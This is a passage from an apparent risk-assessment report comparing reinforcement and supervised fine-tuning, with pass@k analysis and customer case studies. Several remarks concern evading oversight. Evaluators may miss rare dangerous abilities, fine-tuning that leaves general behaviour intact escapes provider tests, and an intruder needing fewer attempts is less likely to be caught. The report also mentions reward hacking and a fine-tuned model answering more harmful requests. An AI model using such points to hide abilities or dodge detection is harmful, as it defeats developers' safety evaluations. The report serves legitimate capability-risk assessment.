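so the model's pass@100 is about 63 percent. This helps only a user who can tell which attempt succeeded. Anyone else has 100 answers, of which about one is right, and no way to pick it out. If RFT raises the success rate to 50 percent, the user no longer needs to search, because the first answer is as likely to be right as wrong.

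| | 1% success rate | 50% success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the first attempt succeeds | 1% | 50% |
| Average number of attempts until one succeeds | 100 | 2 |
| Chance of completing five such steps without checking any | 1 in 10 billion | 3% |
| Average attempts to complete five steps, checking each one | 500 | 10 |

A user who can't check answers could take the most common of several, but this works poorly when the right answer is rare. In Zhang and colleagues' main run, the starting model found the right answer to 30 percent of the AIME problems at least once in 16 attempts, but the right answer was its most common one for only 17 percent. The trained model got 19 percent right with a single attempt and 26 percent when the researchers took its most common answer.

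RFT customers could skip the training and use their grader to pick out good attempts, but only if the grader works on new tasks. The law firm from the earlier example can score answers only for clauses that its lawyers have already categorized, and it wants the model for clauses they haven't. It can't pick the right answer out of 100, so it needs a model that is usually right the first time. A programmer whose tests also work on new code could generate programs until one passes, so RFT would mostly save time and computing power.

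Even a user who can recognize success sometimes cannot risk many failures, because each attempt might use up expensive laboratory materials or leave traces. An intruder who has to try 100 times to break into a monitored network is much more likely to get caught than one who needs two attempts. Pass@k does not account for the consequences of failed attempts, and Yue and colleagues say explicitly that they used it to study the limits of a model's reasoning, not its practical usefulness.

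Rare successes are also easy for a developer to miss. If evaluators give a model ten attempts at a dangerous task that it can do once in 100, they have a 90 percent chance of seeing only failures. If a customer then trained the model to succeed half the time, the training would make a nearly unusable ability usable without adding a new one in Yue and colleagues' sense.

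## Reinforcement and supervised fine-tuning compared

RFT can make a rare ability reliable, but so can SFT if the training examples are good enough. Researchers have compared the two methods many times, with results that seem to conflict. Much of the conflict comes from differences in the SFT examples, which ranged from bare answers to long worked solutions by a stronger model.

### What limits each method

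SFT depends on the quality and coverage of its examples. A model trained to reproduce a lawyer's labels also learns the lawyer's mistakes, and it gets no guidance on types of clause that the examples omit. It also doesn't practice recovering from its own errors, because the examples show someone else's work. Jiang and colleagues note that errors can therefore compound once the model's output departs from the training examples.

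Unlike supervised fine-tuning, RFT can reward an answer that nobody demonstrated. But it can reinforce only attempts the model makes, and it improves only what the grader measures.

Jiang and colleagues show how the two are related by writing SFT as a special case of reinforcement learning. If $y^*$ is the example answer to a prompt $x$, and $\pi(y^*\mid x)$ is the probability that the model would write it, SFT changes the weights in the same direction as reinforcement learning with the reward

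$$r(y)=\begin{cases}1/\pi(y^*\mid x) & \text{if } y=y^*\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the model would write the example answer once in a million attempts, the answer would probably never appear during RFT. SFT supplies the answer and in effect gives it a reward of a million, which exactly cancels its rarity. SFT can therefore teach a model to do something it almost never does. But every other correct answer gets no reward, even one that differs from the example by a single word.

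Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) find it odd that the best results come from reinforcement learning, because in theory SFT should be hard to beat. They point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that sampling from a model cannot create new information, and that training a reward model on a dataset can only lose some of what the dataset contained. One likely reason reinforcement learning still does better is that learning to recognize a good answer is often easier than learning to write one. Their argument also doesn't apply to every grader, since a program that runs tests on code provides information that was not in any training example.

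Both methods have limits, but a customer can raise the limit on SFT by finding better examples, and a stronger model is often the best source. Training a model on another model's answers is called distillation. DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning when it released R1 in January 2025, using the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for both. The version trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning scored 47 percent on AIME 2024, while the version trained with SFT on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1 scored 72.6 percent.

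The smaller model had probably learned ways of reasoning from R1 that it rarely or never found by itself. But DeepSeek had used reinforcement learning to make R1. Distillation passes on abilities another model already has, so it can bring a weak model closer to the strongest one available but does little to improve the strongest.

### The origin of "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

The best-known comparison is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, which Chu, Zhai and colleagues published in January 2025. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks and then changed a rule in each.

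In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an expression equal to 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model followed directions through city streets. Training used compass directions, and the test used left and right. Both tasks came in a text version and an image version. The table gives percentage scores under the changed rules.

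| Task | Before | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Reinforcement learning raised the scores by 3 to 11 points, while supervised fine-tuning lowered all of them. The collapse in navigation probably happened because the model kept answering in compass directions, as every training example had, and not because it had forgotten how to follow a route.

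Later work attributes SFT's poor generalization more to the training examples than to the method. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that ordinary SFT can generalize as well as reinforcement learning, or better, when it has appropriate data. Varied rules are an obvious candidate, since a model trained only on examples where kings count as 10 can fit them without using the line of the prompt that states the rule. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) add in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that Chu and colleagues trained without long worked reasoning.

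The slogan also omits part of the original finding. According to *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), Chu and colleagues found that SFT was an indispensable first step because it stabilized the format of the model's output before reinforcement learning began.

### Giving both methods the same amount of data

Hou and colleagues revisited the slogan in November 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on math problems, using reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning separately, then tested the resulting models on math and on 12 other sets of tasks, including science, planning and questions in other languages. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on the other tasks from 33.8 to 43.8.

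The supervised fine-tuning runs first used one correct solution per problem, taken either from a larger model, Qwen3-14B, or from the model that reinforcement learning had just produced. Training on either source matched reinforcement learning on math but did worse on the other tasks. Results on those tasks were poorer with the larger model's solutions, even though that model was better at math.

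This comparison favored reinforcement learning, which had used eight attempts per problem. Hou and colleagues therefore enlarged the SFT dataset in stages.

| SFT data | Examples | Result on tasks outside math |
|---|---|---|
| One correct solution per problem | About 15,000 | Worse than reinforcement learning |
| One for each problem solved during reinforcement learning | About 10,000 | Better than with 15,000 |
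| As many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had found | About 39,000 | Slightly worse than reinforcement learning |
| As many attempts as reinforcement learning had used, right or wrong | About 138,000 | As good as reinforcement learning |
| The same number, with 90 percent from the reinforcement-trained model and 10 percent from Qwen3-14B | About 138,000 | Better than reinforcement learning |

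The fourth dataset includes about 98,000 solutions with wrong final answers, but training on them still helped. Hou and colleagues suggest that many of these solutions contain correct steps. They also had a model label the methods used in the solutions, and it identified 138 methods. Larger datasets covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on these datasets used the rare methods more often and solved more questions with them.

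They prove a version of this for a highly simplified, one-layer model. In that model, reinforcement learning spreads probability evenly over all the correct methods, while SFT generalizes only to methods that are common enough in its examples. However, the proof assumes that reinforcement learning optimizes the exact average reward, so the model never has to find a rare success by chance, which is the main difficulty in practice.

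Answer format may explain part of the early gap. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the reinforcement-trained model scored 45.7 percent and the model trained on Qwen3-14B's solutions scored 1.1 percent. Guessing would give about 10 percent, so the scoring program probably couldn't find the second model's answers. This test accounts for 3.7 points of the difference between the two models' averages.

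The best dataset came mostly from a model that reinforcement learning had already improved, so the experiment doesn't show that SFT could have replaced reinforcement learning. After that training, others could copy the result with SFT alone, so one successful RFT run can benefit people who have no grader.

Hou and colleagues built their first datasets by sampling up to 128 attempts at each problem and keeping a correct one. A customer with a grader could do the same with any model they can query, upload the correct attempts as SFT examples, and repeat the process with the improved model. This is a crude form of RFT that reinforces successes without directly discouraging failures. A provider that sells only SFT therefore cannot be sure that its customers aren't training against graders.

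### Copying a stronger model's reasoning

In April 2026, Ren and colleagues published a study of when SFT on long reasoning carries over to other subjects. Their main dataset has 20,480 math problems with solutions by Qwen3-32B, all with correct final answers. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on this dataset for eight passes, then repeated the experiment with other data. The table shows the model's scores on AIME 2024 (math), LiveCodeBench (programming) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science).

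| Training data | AIME 2024 | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% |
| Full reasoning and solutions | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| The same solutions without the reasoning | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| NuminaMath, a public set with lower-quality solutions | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% |
| Reasoning about Countdown, the number game | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% |

The reasoning accounts for nearly all of the gain in math. When trained without it, the model still saw a short step-by-step solution to every problem but improved by only 2.3 points on AIME. Even reasoning about a number game helped more than those solutions, presumably because it taught habits such as checking a result and going back after a mistake.

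Ren and colleagues also argue that earlier studies found SFT generalizes poorly because they trained too briefly. After one pass through the data, their own model had improved in math but had gained little on some other tests and lost ground on others. With more training, most of those other scores rose above their starting points. Repeating examples helped more than adding new ones. With the same number of updates, eight passes over 2,500 examples brought the model to 61.7 percent on AIME, compared with 48.0 percent for one pass over 20,000. A gain that large from 2,500 examples suggests that SFT, like RFT, was mostly bringing out abilities the model already had.

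The benefit depended heavily on the starting model. InternLM2.5-20B's score on AIME rose only from 1.7 to 16.7 percent, and some weaker models gained almost nothing or got worse. These models tended to copy the length of the reasoning without its useful patterns.

Ren and colleagues did not run reinforcement learning, so their results can't show which method is better. Hou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to raise a smaller, older model's score on the same competition from 4.7 to 14.2 percent. The difference in models could explain much of the contrast between the two studies, but DeepSeek also found a large advantage for copying a stronger model in an experiment with a single starting model.

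### Comparisons on practical tasks

An, Jungo and colleagues compared the methods on Swiss legal translation in *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026). In this task, the customer has correct translations but no record of the translators' reasoning. The researchers trained three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters on about 18,000 sentence pairs. SFT used the translations as examples. GRPO used them in a grader that measured how closely the characters in each attempt matched the reference translation and added points for following a fixed format, with reasoning first.

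GRPO did better than SFT with all three models, even though it made only one pass through the data and SFT could make up to ten. The grader's similarity measure was also one of the four used in the test, which gave GRPO an advantage on that measure. Adding DeepSeek-R1's reasoning to the SFT examples did not consistently help, unlike in the math experiments, perhaps because translating a sentence depends less on long reasoning.

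Jesson, of the software company TensorZero, compared OpenAI's SFT and RFT services in *Is OpenAI's Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (RFT) Worth It?* and got mixed results. RFT helped with a coding task where SFT had failed. In extracting data from text, RFT helped when there were few examples, but SFT on a larger dataset did better and cost much less. In customer service, SFT did better and RFT made the model worse. One test of each kind is weak evidence about coding or customer service in general, but the results show that RFT is not reliably the stronger method.

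The starting model's ability also seems to matter. *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared the methods on models that process both images and text. SFT gave larger gains on the weaker models, while reinforcement learning helped more as the models got stronger. The paper attributes this to weak models producing too few useful successes for reinforcement learning to work with. Running SFT first eased this problem and helped the weaker models most.

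*When Does RL Actually Help Fine-Tuning?*, a Microsoft paper from August 2026, tested GRPO after SFT on structured generation, in which a model has to produce output in a fixed format. After controlling for task difficulty, it concluded that room for improvement is not enough by itself for GRPO to help. A model that fails every time, for example, has the most room to improve but gives GRPO nothing to learn from. Customers therefore can't assume that RFT will be most useful where a model still makes many mistakes after SFT.

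SFT doesn't always solve that problem. In *Difficulty-Aware Semantic-ID Optimization for Generative Recommendation*, Xue (2026) trained a model to recommend items by generating their codes. After SFT, the right item was still missing from the model's first 16 candidates for many prompts. To address this, Xue started some attempts with the first part of the correct code and gave partial credit for codes that began correctly. This approach improved on an ordinary GRPO method in 11 of 12 measures.

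### Which method forgets more

Fine-tuning a model on one task can make it worse at others, which researchers call forgetting. Most direct comparisons find that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, which otherwise defends SFT, cites one study in which models trained on math by reinforcement learning also improved at other tasks, while models trained by SFT often got worse at tasks that didn't require reasoning. It also cites a study linking forgetting to how far training moves a model from its original behavior, and reinforcement learning moves it less.

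This is probably because RFT trains the model on its own outputs, which leaves most of its style unchanged. SFT on a lawyer's explanations also changes the model's vocabulary, sentence length and layout, whether or not these affect accuracy. The same explanation fits Hou and colleagues' finding that examples from a model similar to the one being trained worked better than examples from a stronger model.

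However, training a model on its own outputs does not always preserve its other skills. *ACLArena* (2026), which trains agents on several skills in stages, tested a self-distillation method called SDFT. SDFT raised a model's score on multi-step searches from 25.0 to 38.0, but its score fell from 45.9 to 21.7 on a customer-support test for a phone company and from 84.8 to 53.6 on following instructions.

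SFT also does not always cause broad forgetting. In Ren and colleagues' main experiment, the model scored higher on instruction following and truthfulness after training than before. But it also answered more harmful requests, sometimes after writing in its reasoning that the answer was for educational purposes. This increase was much larger when the training examples included reasoning, even though all the examples were about math.

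Reinforcement learning can also repair some of the damage from SFT. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) tested models on tasks unlike those in their training. SFT made the models worse at these tasks, and later reinforcement learning restored much of the lost ability but did not fundamentally improve on it. According to an abstract of the study on the website of Mila, a research institute in Montreal, this worked only if the SFT had been neither too short nor too long.

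Forgetting is a serious problem for a company that wants a general assistant, but it matters less to someone who wants a single dangerous ability and can keep the starting model for everything else. Forgetting may even help a provider notice that the model has changed. If RFT leaves the rest of the model's behavior mostly intact, a general test is less likely to reveal what the customer trained it to do.

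### Using one after the other

Most developers use both methods, usually starting with SFT. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, describes the standard sequence as pre-training, then training on full reasoning traces, then reinforcement learning. The middle stage overlaps with SFT, and Lambert calls it crucial to making reinforcement learning work at scale. DeepSeek trained R1 with SFT, then reinforcement learning, then SFT on successful attempts, then reinforcement learning again.

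The first round of SFT often teaches basics such as how to call a tool or where to put the answer. In *ACLArena*, models that went straight to reinforcement learning on search tasks produced fewer valid outputs and ran out of space more often. SFT fixed the format, and reinforcement learning provided most of the later improvement. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, training hardly worked without SFT, because the starting model followed the task so poorly that nearly every attempt scored badly. Models with little or no SFT were also prone to reward hacking.

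A model that already follows instructions may not need SFT before reinforcement learning. R1-Zero learned without SFT, and Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, in *RL Excursions during Pre-training*, found that reinforcement learning can work even on a partly pre-trained model, often matching the results of SFT followed by reinforcement learning. On harder problems, the choice of pre-training data affected the results more than model size did. According to *Primitives and Paths* (2026), which reviews these experiments, reinforcement learning after SFT tended to concentrate the model on fewer answers, while reinforcement learning alone could improve both pass@1 and pass@k. The dispute over whether RFT adds abilities may therefore stem partly from differences in the models' earlier training.

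*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) found that a high score after SFT does not reliably predict a high score after reinforcement learning, because simple or very similar examples can inflate the SFT score. A customer who can afford it should therefore try RFT from several SFT versions of the model, not just the highest-scoring one.

On-policy distillation, a newer approach, combines features of both methods. The student model writes its own attempts, as in RFT, and a stronger teacher model judges each token. This gives the student detailed guidance about its own mistakes, which neither a fixed set of examples nor a single score provides. Lambert reports that several developers now train a separate specialist model for each field, often with reinforcement learning, and then use on-policy distillation to combine the specialists' abilities in one model.

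### When each method gives the larger gain

SFT usually gives the larger gain when the model almost never succeeds and someone can provide good worked solutions. Its advantage is largest when the model learns from a better model that shows its reasoning, as long as it is capable enough to follow that reasoning. SFT is also better for teaching new facts. Suitable examples may be hard to get for a dangerous task, because closed models often refuse to write them and few human experts would be willing to help.

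RFT usually gives the larger gain when the model already succeeds occasionally, the grader is accurate, and the customer has tests or correct answers but no good explanations of how to reach them. The law firm from the earlier example is in this position, because its lawyers have labeled clauses without writing down their reasoning.

RFT can improve a model further than SFT can mainly on tasks where people can check a result that neither they nor any available model can reliably produce. SFT then has few good examples to train on, whereas RFT can build on a few lucky successes or on partial credit. On most other tasks, a customer with both examples and a grader will probably gain most by using SFT and then RFT. A developer who tries only one of the two before release could underestimate what that customer can achieve.

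## Gains reported on customers' own tasks

Reported gains from RFT on practical tasks range from about 4 to 40 percentage points. Most figures come from companies that sell the training or have used it to build a product, and few accounts are detailed enough to show how much of the gain came from the training.

### Figures from the sellers

When OpenAI opened RFT to verified organizations in May 2025, it publicized results from early customers. VentureBeat listed these results. The F1 scores in the table fall when a model misses items or flags wrong ones.

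| Customer | Task | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Accordance | Tax analysis | Accuracy improved by 39%, ahead of all leading models |
| Ambience Healthcare | Assigning medical codes | 12 points above physicians |
| Harvey | Extracting citations from legal documents | F1 improved by 20% |
| Runloop | Writing code for Stripe's payment service | 12% improvement |
| Milo | Complex scheduling | 25 points more correct |
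| SafetyKit | Content moderation | F1 rose from 86% to 90% |

Only SafetyKit's result includes scores from before and after training. The gain closed more than a quarter of the gap to a perfect score, though it was small in absolute terms. Accordance's 39 percent could be a relative gain, such as a rise from 50 to about 70 percent or from 20 to 28 percent, or a gain in percentage points, such as a rise from 50 to 89 percent. Ambience compared its model with physicians, which doesn't show how much the training added.

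Amazon's figure is even harder to interpret, because AWS advertises average accuracy gains of 66 percent over the starting models without naming the tasks or giving any scores. This is almost certainly a relative gain, since a gain of 66 points would require an average starting score of 34 percent or less. Averages of relative gains depend heavily on the weakest starting scores. If one model improves from 5 to 15 percent and another from 80 to 84 percent, the average relative gain is over 100 percent, although scores rise by an average of only seven points.

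Sellers also choose which customers to feature. OpenAI groups its early successes into writing working code, extracting facts into a fixed format and applying complex rules, all of which are fairly easy to grade. Microsoft's *o4-mini Reinforcement Fine-tuning (RFT) Now Generally Available on Azure AI Foundry* (Muralidharan, 2025) uses DraftWise, a legal technology company, as its example but gives no score for it. Jesson's independent tests, by contrast, included a customer-service task on which RFT made the model worse.

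These successes therefore don't show what a typical customer can expect. But a developer making an inability argument needs to know what the most successful customer could achieve, so the missing details are a bigger problem for that developer than the selection.

### Bridgewater's document filter

Some customers of Thinking Machines Lab, which sells Tinker, have published more detail. One of them, the hedge fund Bridgewater, trained a model to filter financial documents. The model decides, for example, whether a news article matters to a senior investor, or where the boilerplate in an email begins. Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, written by Bridgewater's AI group, gives the average accuracy on six such tasks. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI* identifies GPT-5.5 as the best general model in the comparison.

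| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B before training | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-235B after standard GRPO | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-235B after the final training recipe | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.5 with the best prompts | 78.2% |

Standard GRPO added almost 29 points, but the model still trailed GPT-5.5. To surpass it, Bridgewater alternated batches from the six tasks, changed how the training objective limits each update, and penalized the model for drifting from its best earlier checkpoint. Removing any one of these changes lowered accuracy to between 72 and 75 percent. The lead over GPT-5.5 thus depended on control over the training loop, which Tinker offers and OpenAI's RFT service did not.

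It also depended on expert labels. Bridgewater first bought labels from non-experts, and models trained on them did poorly because many were wrong. It then trained a model on those labels and asked its investors to review only the examples where the model's answer differed from the label. OpenAI advises against tasks that a model can guess, but several of the tasks have just two or three possible answers, so guessing evidently doesn't always prevent large gains.

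Training may have achieved less than the starting score suggests. General models averaged about 50 percent when the prompt only stated the task, and reached the mid-70s after experts rewrote the prompts. Bridgewater doesn't specify which prompts Qwen had when it scored 44.8 percent. If it had the simple ones, better prompts alone might have produced much of the gain.

Bridgewater also didn't report an SFT baseline, although it had the labels to run one. Without that baseline, readers can't tell how much of the gain SFT could have produced. In a Thinking Machines Lab chart for a different method, self-distillation, a small Qwen model scored 42.9 percent on a tool-use test before training, 63.2 percent after ordinary SFT and 70.6 percent after self-distillation. If the chart had left out the SFT result, self-distillation would seem responsible for all 28 points, when SFT could have provided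 20 of them. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* adds that Bridgewater's numbers come from an internal evaluation.

### Turning questions into database queries

Another detailed case uses BIRD, a public benchmark in which a model translates ordinary questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. In *Putting Task Expertise into RL*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight model Kimi-K2.6 on about 2,500 BIRD examples. Their grader ran the model's query and compared the result with that of a reference query.

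Experts checked the references before training and found that 52 percent were wrong. After training on the corrected set, the model scored 88.6 percent on a corrected version of BIRD's test, while GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 scored in the mid-80s. The survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) reports that training on corrected examples instead of the originals raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points with the same algorithm. A model could learn the original mistakes. In one test in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026), a model trained on uncorrected data removed duplicates properly in only five of the 30 problems that required it.

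The grader also rewarded queries that were wrong but happened to give the right result on the example database. In a trial run, these made up about a third of the rewarded queries. For instance, a query that averages the prices of individual items will give the same result as one that averages order totals if every order contains one item. Zhu and colleagues added a program that checks whether two queries are equivalent, and reduced the reward when they weren't. They also penalized the model for ignoring background information in the prompt. These changes raised the score to 91.4 percent.

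When the model made 16 attempts and took the most common result, it scored 92.97 percent, just above the human score of 92.96 percent. But the human score comes from the original benchmark, and Zhu and colleagues tested the model on a version with many corrected answers, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable.

### ThinkingBox and repeatable success

ThinkingBox, a Microsoft project, grades agents on the records they leave in a simulated company's database. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Guy, 2026) describes the project's 507 test tasks from areas such as retail, hospitality, car insurance and IT support. An agent can take any valid route to the required result, but it fails if it makes a wrong or extra change or omits a necessary one. In an example from Microsoft, the grader checks that a traveler's request for a quiet room appears in the booking and that the support ticket is marked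 as solved. For some tasks, a second model also checks part of the agent's reply.

In October 2026, Microsoft released the code it used to train Qwen3.8-27B with this grader. PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a detailed account of Microsoft's post on Hugging Face, reports that training took 50 steps of GRPO on 187 tasks. The researchers picked tasks on which the starting model succeeded only some of the time. After training, they ran the starting and trained models 20 times each on every test task.

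| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 51.7% | 60.8% |
| Tasks solved in all 20 attempts | 38 | 107 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 453 | 446 |

Microsoft could accurately describe this run as a 9-point gain in average success, an 18 percent relative gain, or a 182 percent increase in the number of tasks the model always solves. The last figure matters most to a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised. The number of tasks solved at least once fell slightly, which fits Yue and colleagues' finding that training mainly improves reliability.

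In an example from *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026), a traveler asks to change a $1,450 hotel booking, which company policy allows only with a manager's approval. The starting model made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts, while the trained model left the booking and payments unchanged every time. The starting model could evidently follow the policy, but usually didn't.

It is less clear how far the gain extends to new kinds of work, because Microsoft's post says the test covers different domains from the training tasks, while the project's documentation says the domains are the same and only the tasks are new. PyTorchKR also notes that Microsoft hasn't released the 187 training tasks, only 39 examples, and that one of the required data repositories was unavailable in late October. Outsiders therefore could not immediately repeat the run from the published method.

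### Tasks with many right answers

RFT took the chemistry model ether0 well beyond the demonstrations available for SFT. Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025) describe the model in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*. At FutureHouse, a research organization in San Francisco, they trained Mistral-Small-24B, a general model, on 640,730 problems whose answers are molecules or reactions.

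The graders varied by task. When the task was to propose a molecule with a particular formula, a program checked the formula. When it was to propose a more soluble version of a molecule, a separate model predicted the solubility. When it was to work out how to make a molecule, the grader checked that suppliers sold the ingredients and used another model to predict whether they would react to produce that molecule.

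Mistral needed some SFT first. The researchers had DeepSeek-R1 write example reasoning and kept 14,021 shortened examples, even if the answers were wrong, because R1 solved fewer than 1 percent of the problems in many categories. They then used GRPO to train seven specialist models, combined the specialists' successful answers in one model through SFT, and ran GRPO again. R1's examples could teach the format and some habits of reasoning, but they contained few correct solutions, so most of the skill had to come from the graders and the model's own attempts.

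In every category of open-ended question, ether0 was more accurate than OpenAI's o1, the other general models tested, and four human experts working without internet searches. On multiple-choice questions it scored 50.1 percent, slightly below o1's 52.2 percent. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that open-ended questions suit reinforcement learning better because many have several correct answers, which leaves more room to explore. ether0 reached 70 percent accuracy at predicting reaction products after training on 46,000 examples. Molecular Transformer, an older specialized model, scored 64.1 percent after supervised training on nearly 480,000.

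The comparison with general models favors ether0, since it was trained on the kinds of problems in the test. Some of its graders were predictive models, which can be wrong. ether0 also sometimes proposed molecules with undesirable structures until the researchers filtered them out and added a reward for better ones. Training also removed Mistral's general ability to converse and follow instructions.

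*The convergent laboratory* (2026) reports that ether0's chemistry environment works with NeMo Gym, NVIDIA's free software for building reinforcement learning environments. Other groups can now use FutureHouse's tasks and graders to train stronger starting models, instead of building their own.

Some graders measure performance directly and need no reference answer. *Training a 4B model to produce 81% faster query plans than Postgres* (Bansal, 2026) describes training a small Qwen model to suggest how the database software Postgres should carry out a query. The grader timed each suggestion against the database's own plan. In Bansal's example, the database's plan took 118 milliseconds. A suggested plan that took 74 milliseconds scored 0.47, and one that took 163 scored −0.32. These scores match the natural logarithm of the database's time divided by the suggested plan's time. The model can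 therefore score higher by finding a plan faster than any a person has demonstrated.

### Beating the best general models

Small specialized models have beaten the best general models on several narrow tests. Bridgewater's model scored 6.5 points higher than GPT-5.5 in June 2026, and Zhu and colleagues' SQL model outscored its rivals in August. Scale AI's *Scaling enterprise agent performance with reinforcement learning via verifiable feedback loops* reports that its trained agent got 46.9 percent of database queries right, versus 21.9 percent for the best untrained model.

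Fine-tuned models do not always outperform general-purpose ones. On ThinkingBox, the trained Qwen model had a higher average success rate than GPT-6 Astra (60.8 percent versus 58.3), but it solved only 107 tasks in all 20 attempts, while GPT-6 Astra solved 231. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than Qwen on both measures. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) describes a model for office work that scored higher than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the company's own tests, but up to three points lower than the newer Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol.

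Few companies repeat their tests often enough to show how long a lead lasts. *A State-of-the-Art SQL Reasoning Model using RLVR* (2025) describes a model from the data company Databricks that scored 75.7 percent on BIRD, the best single-model score in September 2025. By August 2026, the top score on the leaderboard was 82 percent. A lead may last longer if the right answers depend on a company's private preferences. On Bridgewater's tasks, for example, GPT-5.4 was only slightly more accurate than GPT-5.2.

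Customers can also renew a lead by training a newer model. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) reports that C3 AI, which sells business software, has done this through five generations of its own model. A developer therefore cannot assume that customers can do no better on a narrow task than the best general model.

### When simpler methods weren't enough

C3 AI started customizing models because its proprietary programming system doesn't appear in the public data used to train general ones. Models that could look up the documentation passed only 11 percent of the company's coding tests. Adding agents and tools raised the pass rate to about 60 percent, but each response took around two minutes.

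Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research tools, first tried fairly simple LoRA fine-tuning. This made the models better at the tasks they were trained on but worse at others. The company then continued pre-training a Qwen model on 200 billion tokens of legal, news and other text, and trained it further in several stages. Lorica reports that the resulting model handles only 5 to 10 percent of the AI work in the company's legal assistant, mainly reviewing large collections of documents.

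Both companies had to teach a model a lot of new knowledge, which RFT does poorly, though neither company's experience directly tests RFT. Someone with a similar task would probably need more than a grader and a set of prompts.

### The range of documented gains

The table includes cases with enough detail to calculate a gain in percentage points.

| Task | Before | After | Gain | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
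| Office work, average of six benchmarks | Not stated | Not stated | 4.1 | Reinforcement learning on GLM-5.3 Flash |
| ThinkingBox | 51.7% | 60.8% | 9.1 | GRPO |
| Command-line tasks | 3.1% | 17.0% | 13.9 | SFT, then reinforcement learning |
| Bridgewater's documents, standard method | 44.8% | 73.5% | 28.7 | GRPO |
| Bridgewater's documents, final method | 44.8% | 84.7% | 39.9 | Modified reinforcement learning |

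*How We Improved Terminal-Bench 2.0 Scores by Over 5x*, by Spencer M., Michael E. and Carlos G., reports the command-line result. The gain looks bigger because the starting model was weak. After training, gpt-oss-20b succeeded more than five times as often as before but still failed 83 percent of the tasks.

In the best-documented cases, therefore, a standard method added about 10 to 30 points when the starting model already succeeded about half the time. Bridgewater's experience suggests that a customer with expert labels and control over the training loop can gain around 40 points, though better prompts might have provided part of that. Gains can be larger still when a model starts near zero, as ether0 did on many tasks, but ether0's gains required hundreds of thousands of graded problems and some initial SFT.

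## The data, computing power and skill required

Someone with a few hundred prompts and a simple grader can now run RFT on a small open-weight model for about $100, without managing any hardware. Costs rise steeply for tasks that need simulated software, long sequences of actions or a very large model. In most projects, the hardest thing to get is a set of suitable tasks that a grader can score reliably.

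### How many prompts are enough

Companies that sell RFT recommend starting with a small dataset. Muralidharan tells Microsoft's customers that 100 samples can produce meaningful results on o4-mini, and that RFT needs tens to hundreds of examples to begin with, while SFT typically needs thousands. Amazon's Bedrock service accepts up to 20,000 prompts, according to AWS's *Fine-tune Amazon Nova models with reinforcement fine-tuning*. Successful projects have used from 187 tasks, for Microsoft's ThinkingBox model, to 640,730 problems, for ether0.

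Bauer, Walshe and colleagues (2026) tested the low end of this range in *Learning from Less*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and LoRA on three kinds of computer-generated puzzle. These involved counting the numbers that remain after a series of filters, answering questions about graphs (networks of points and lines), and tracking objects moving on a grid. The researchers rated each puzzle's difficulty by how many of ten language models solved it. Some training sets contained only easy puzzles, and others mixed easy, medium and hard ones equally. The table shows accuracy on new puzzles of all three levels.

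| Puzzle and training set | Before training | 100 prompts | 200 prompts | 500 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, easy | 31.3% | 21.9% | 40.0% | 44.2% |
| Counting, mixed | 31.3% | 44.2% | 43.4% | 35.5% |
| Graphs, easy | 29.4% | 33.3% | 32.9% | 36.5% |
| Graphs, mixed | 29.4% | 29.1% | 32.7% | 34.0% |
| Grid, easy | 26.1% | 49.9% | 56.7% | 53.1% |
| Grid, mixed | 26.1% | 56.6% | 54.3% | 55.7% |

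With 100 mixed prompts, the model's score on the grid puzzles more than doubled. On the counting puzzles, 100 mixed prompts worked as well as 500 easy ones. More prompts didn't always help, probably because the number of training steps was fixed, so the model saw each prompt less often when there were more of them. The graph puzzles improved least, largely because the model often ran out of space before it gave a readable answer. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a few points mean little, and a customer's real task may be more varied than these puzzles. Still, the experiment supports Microsoft's claim that 100 prompts can be enough for a narrow task.

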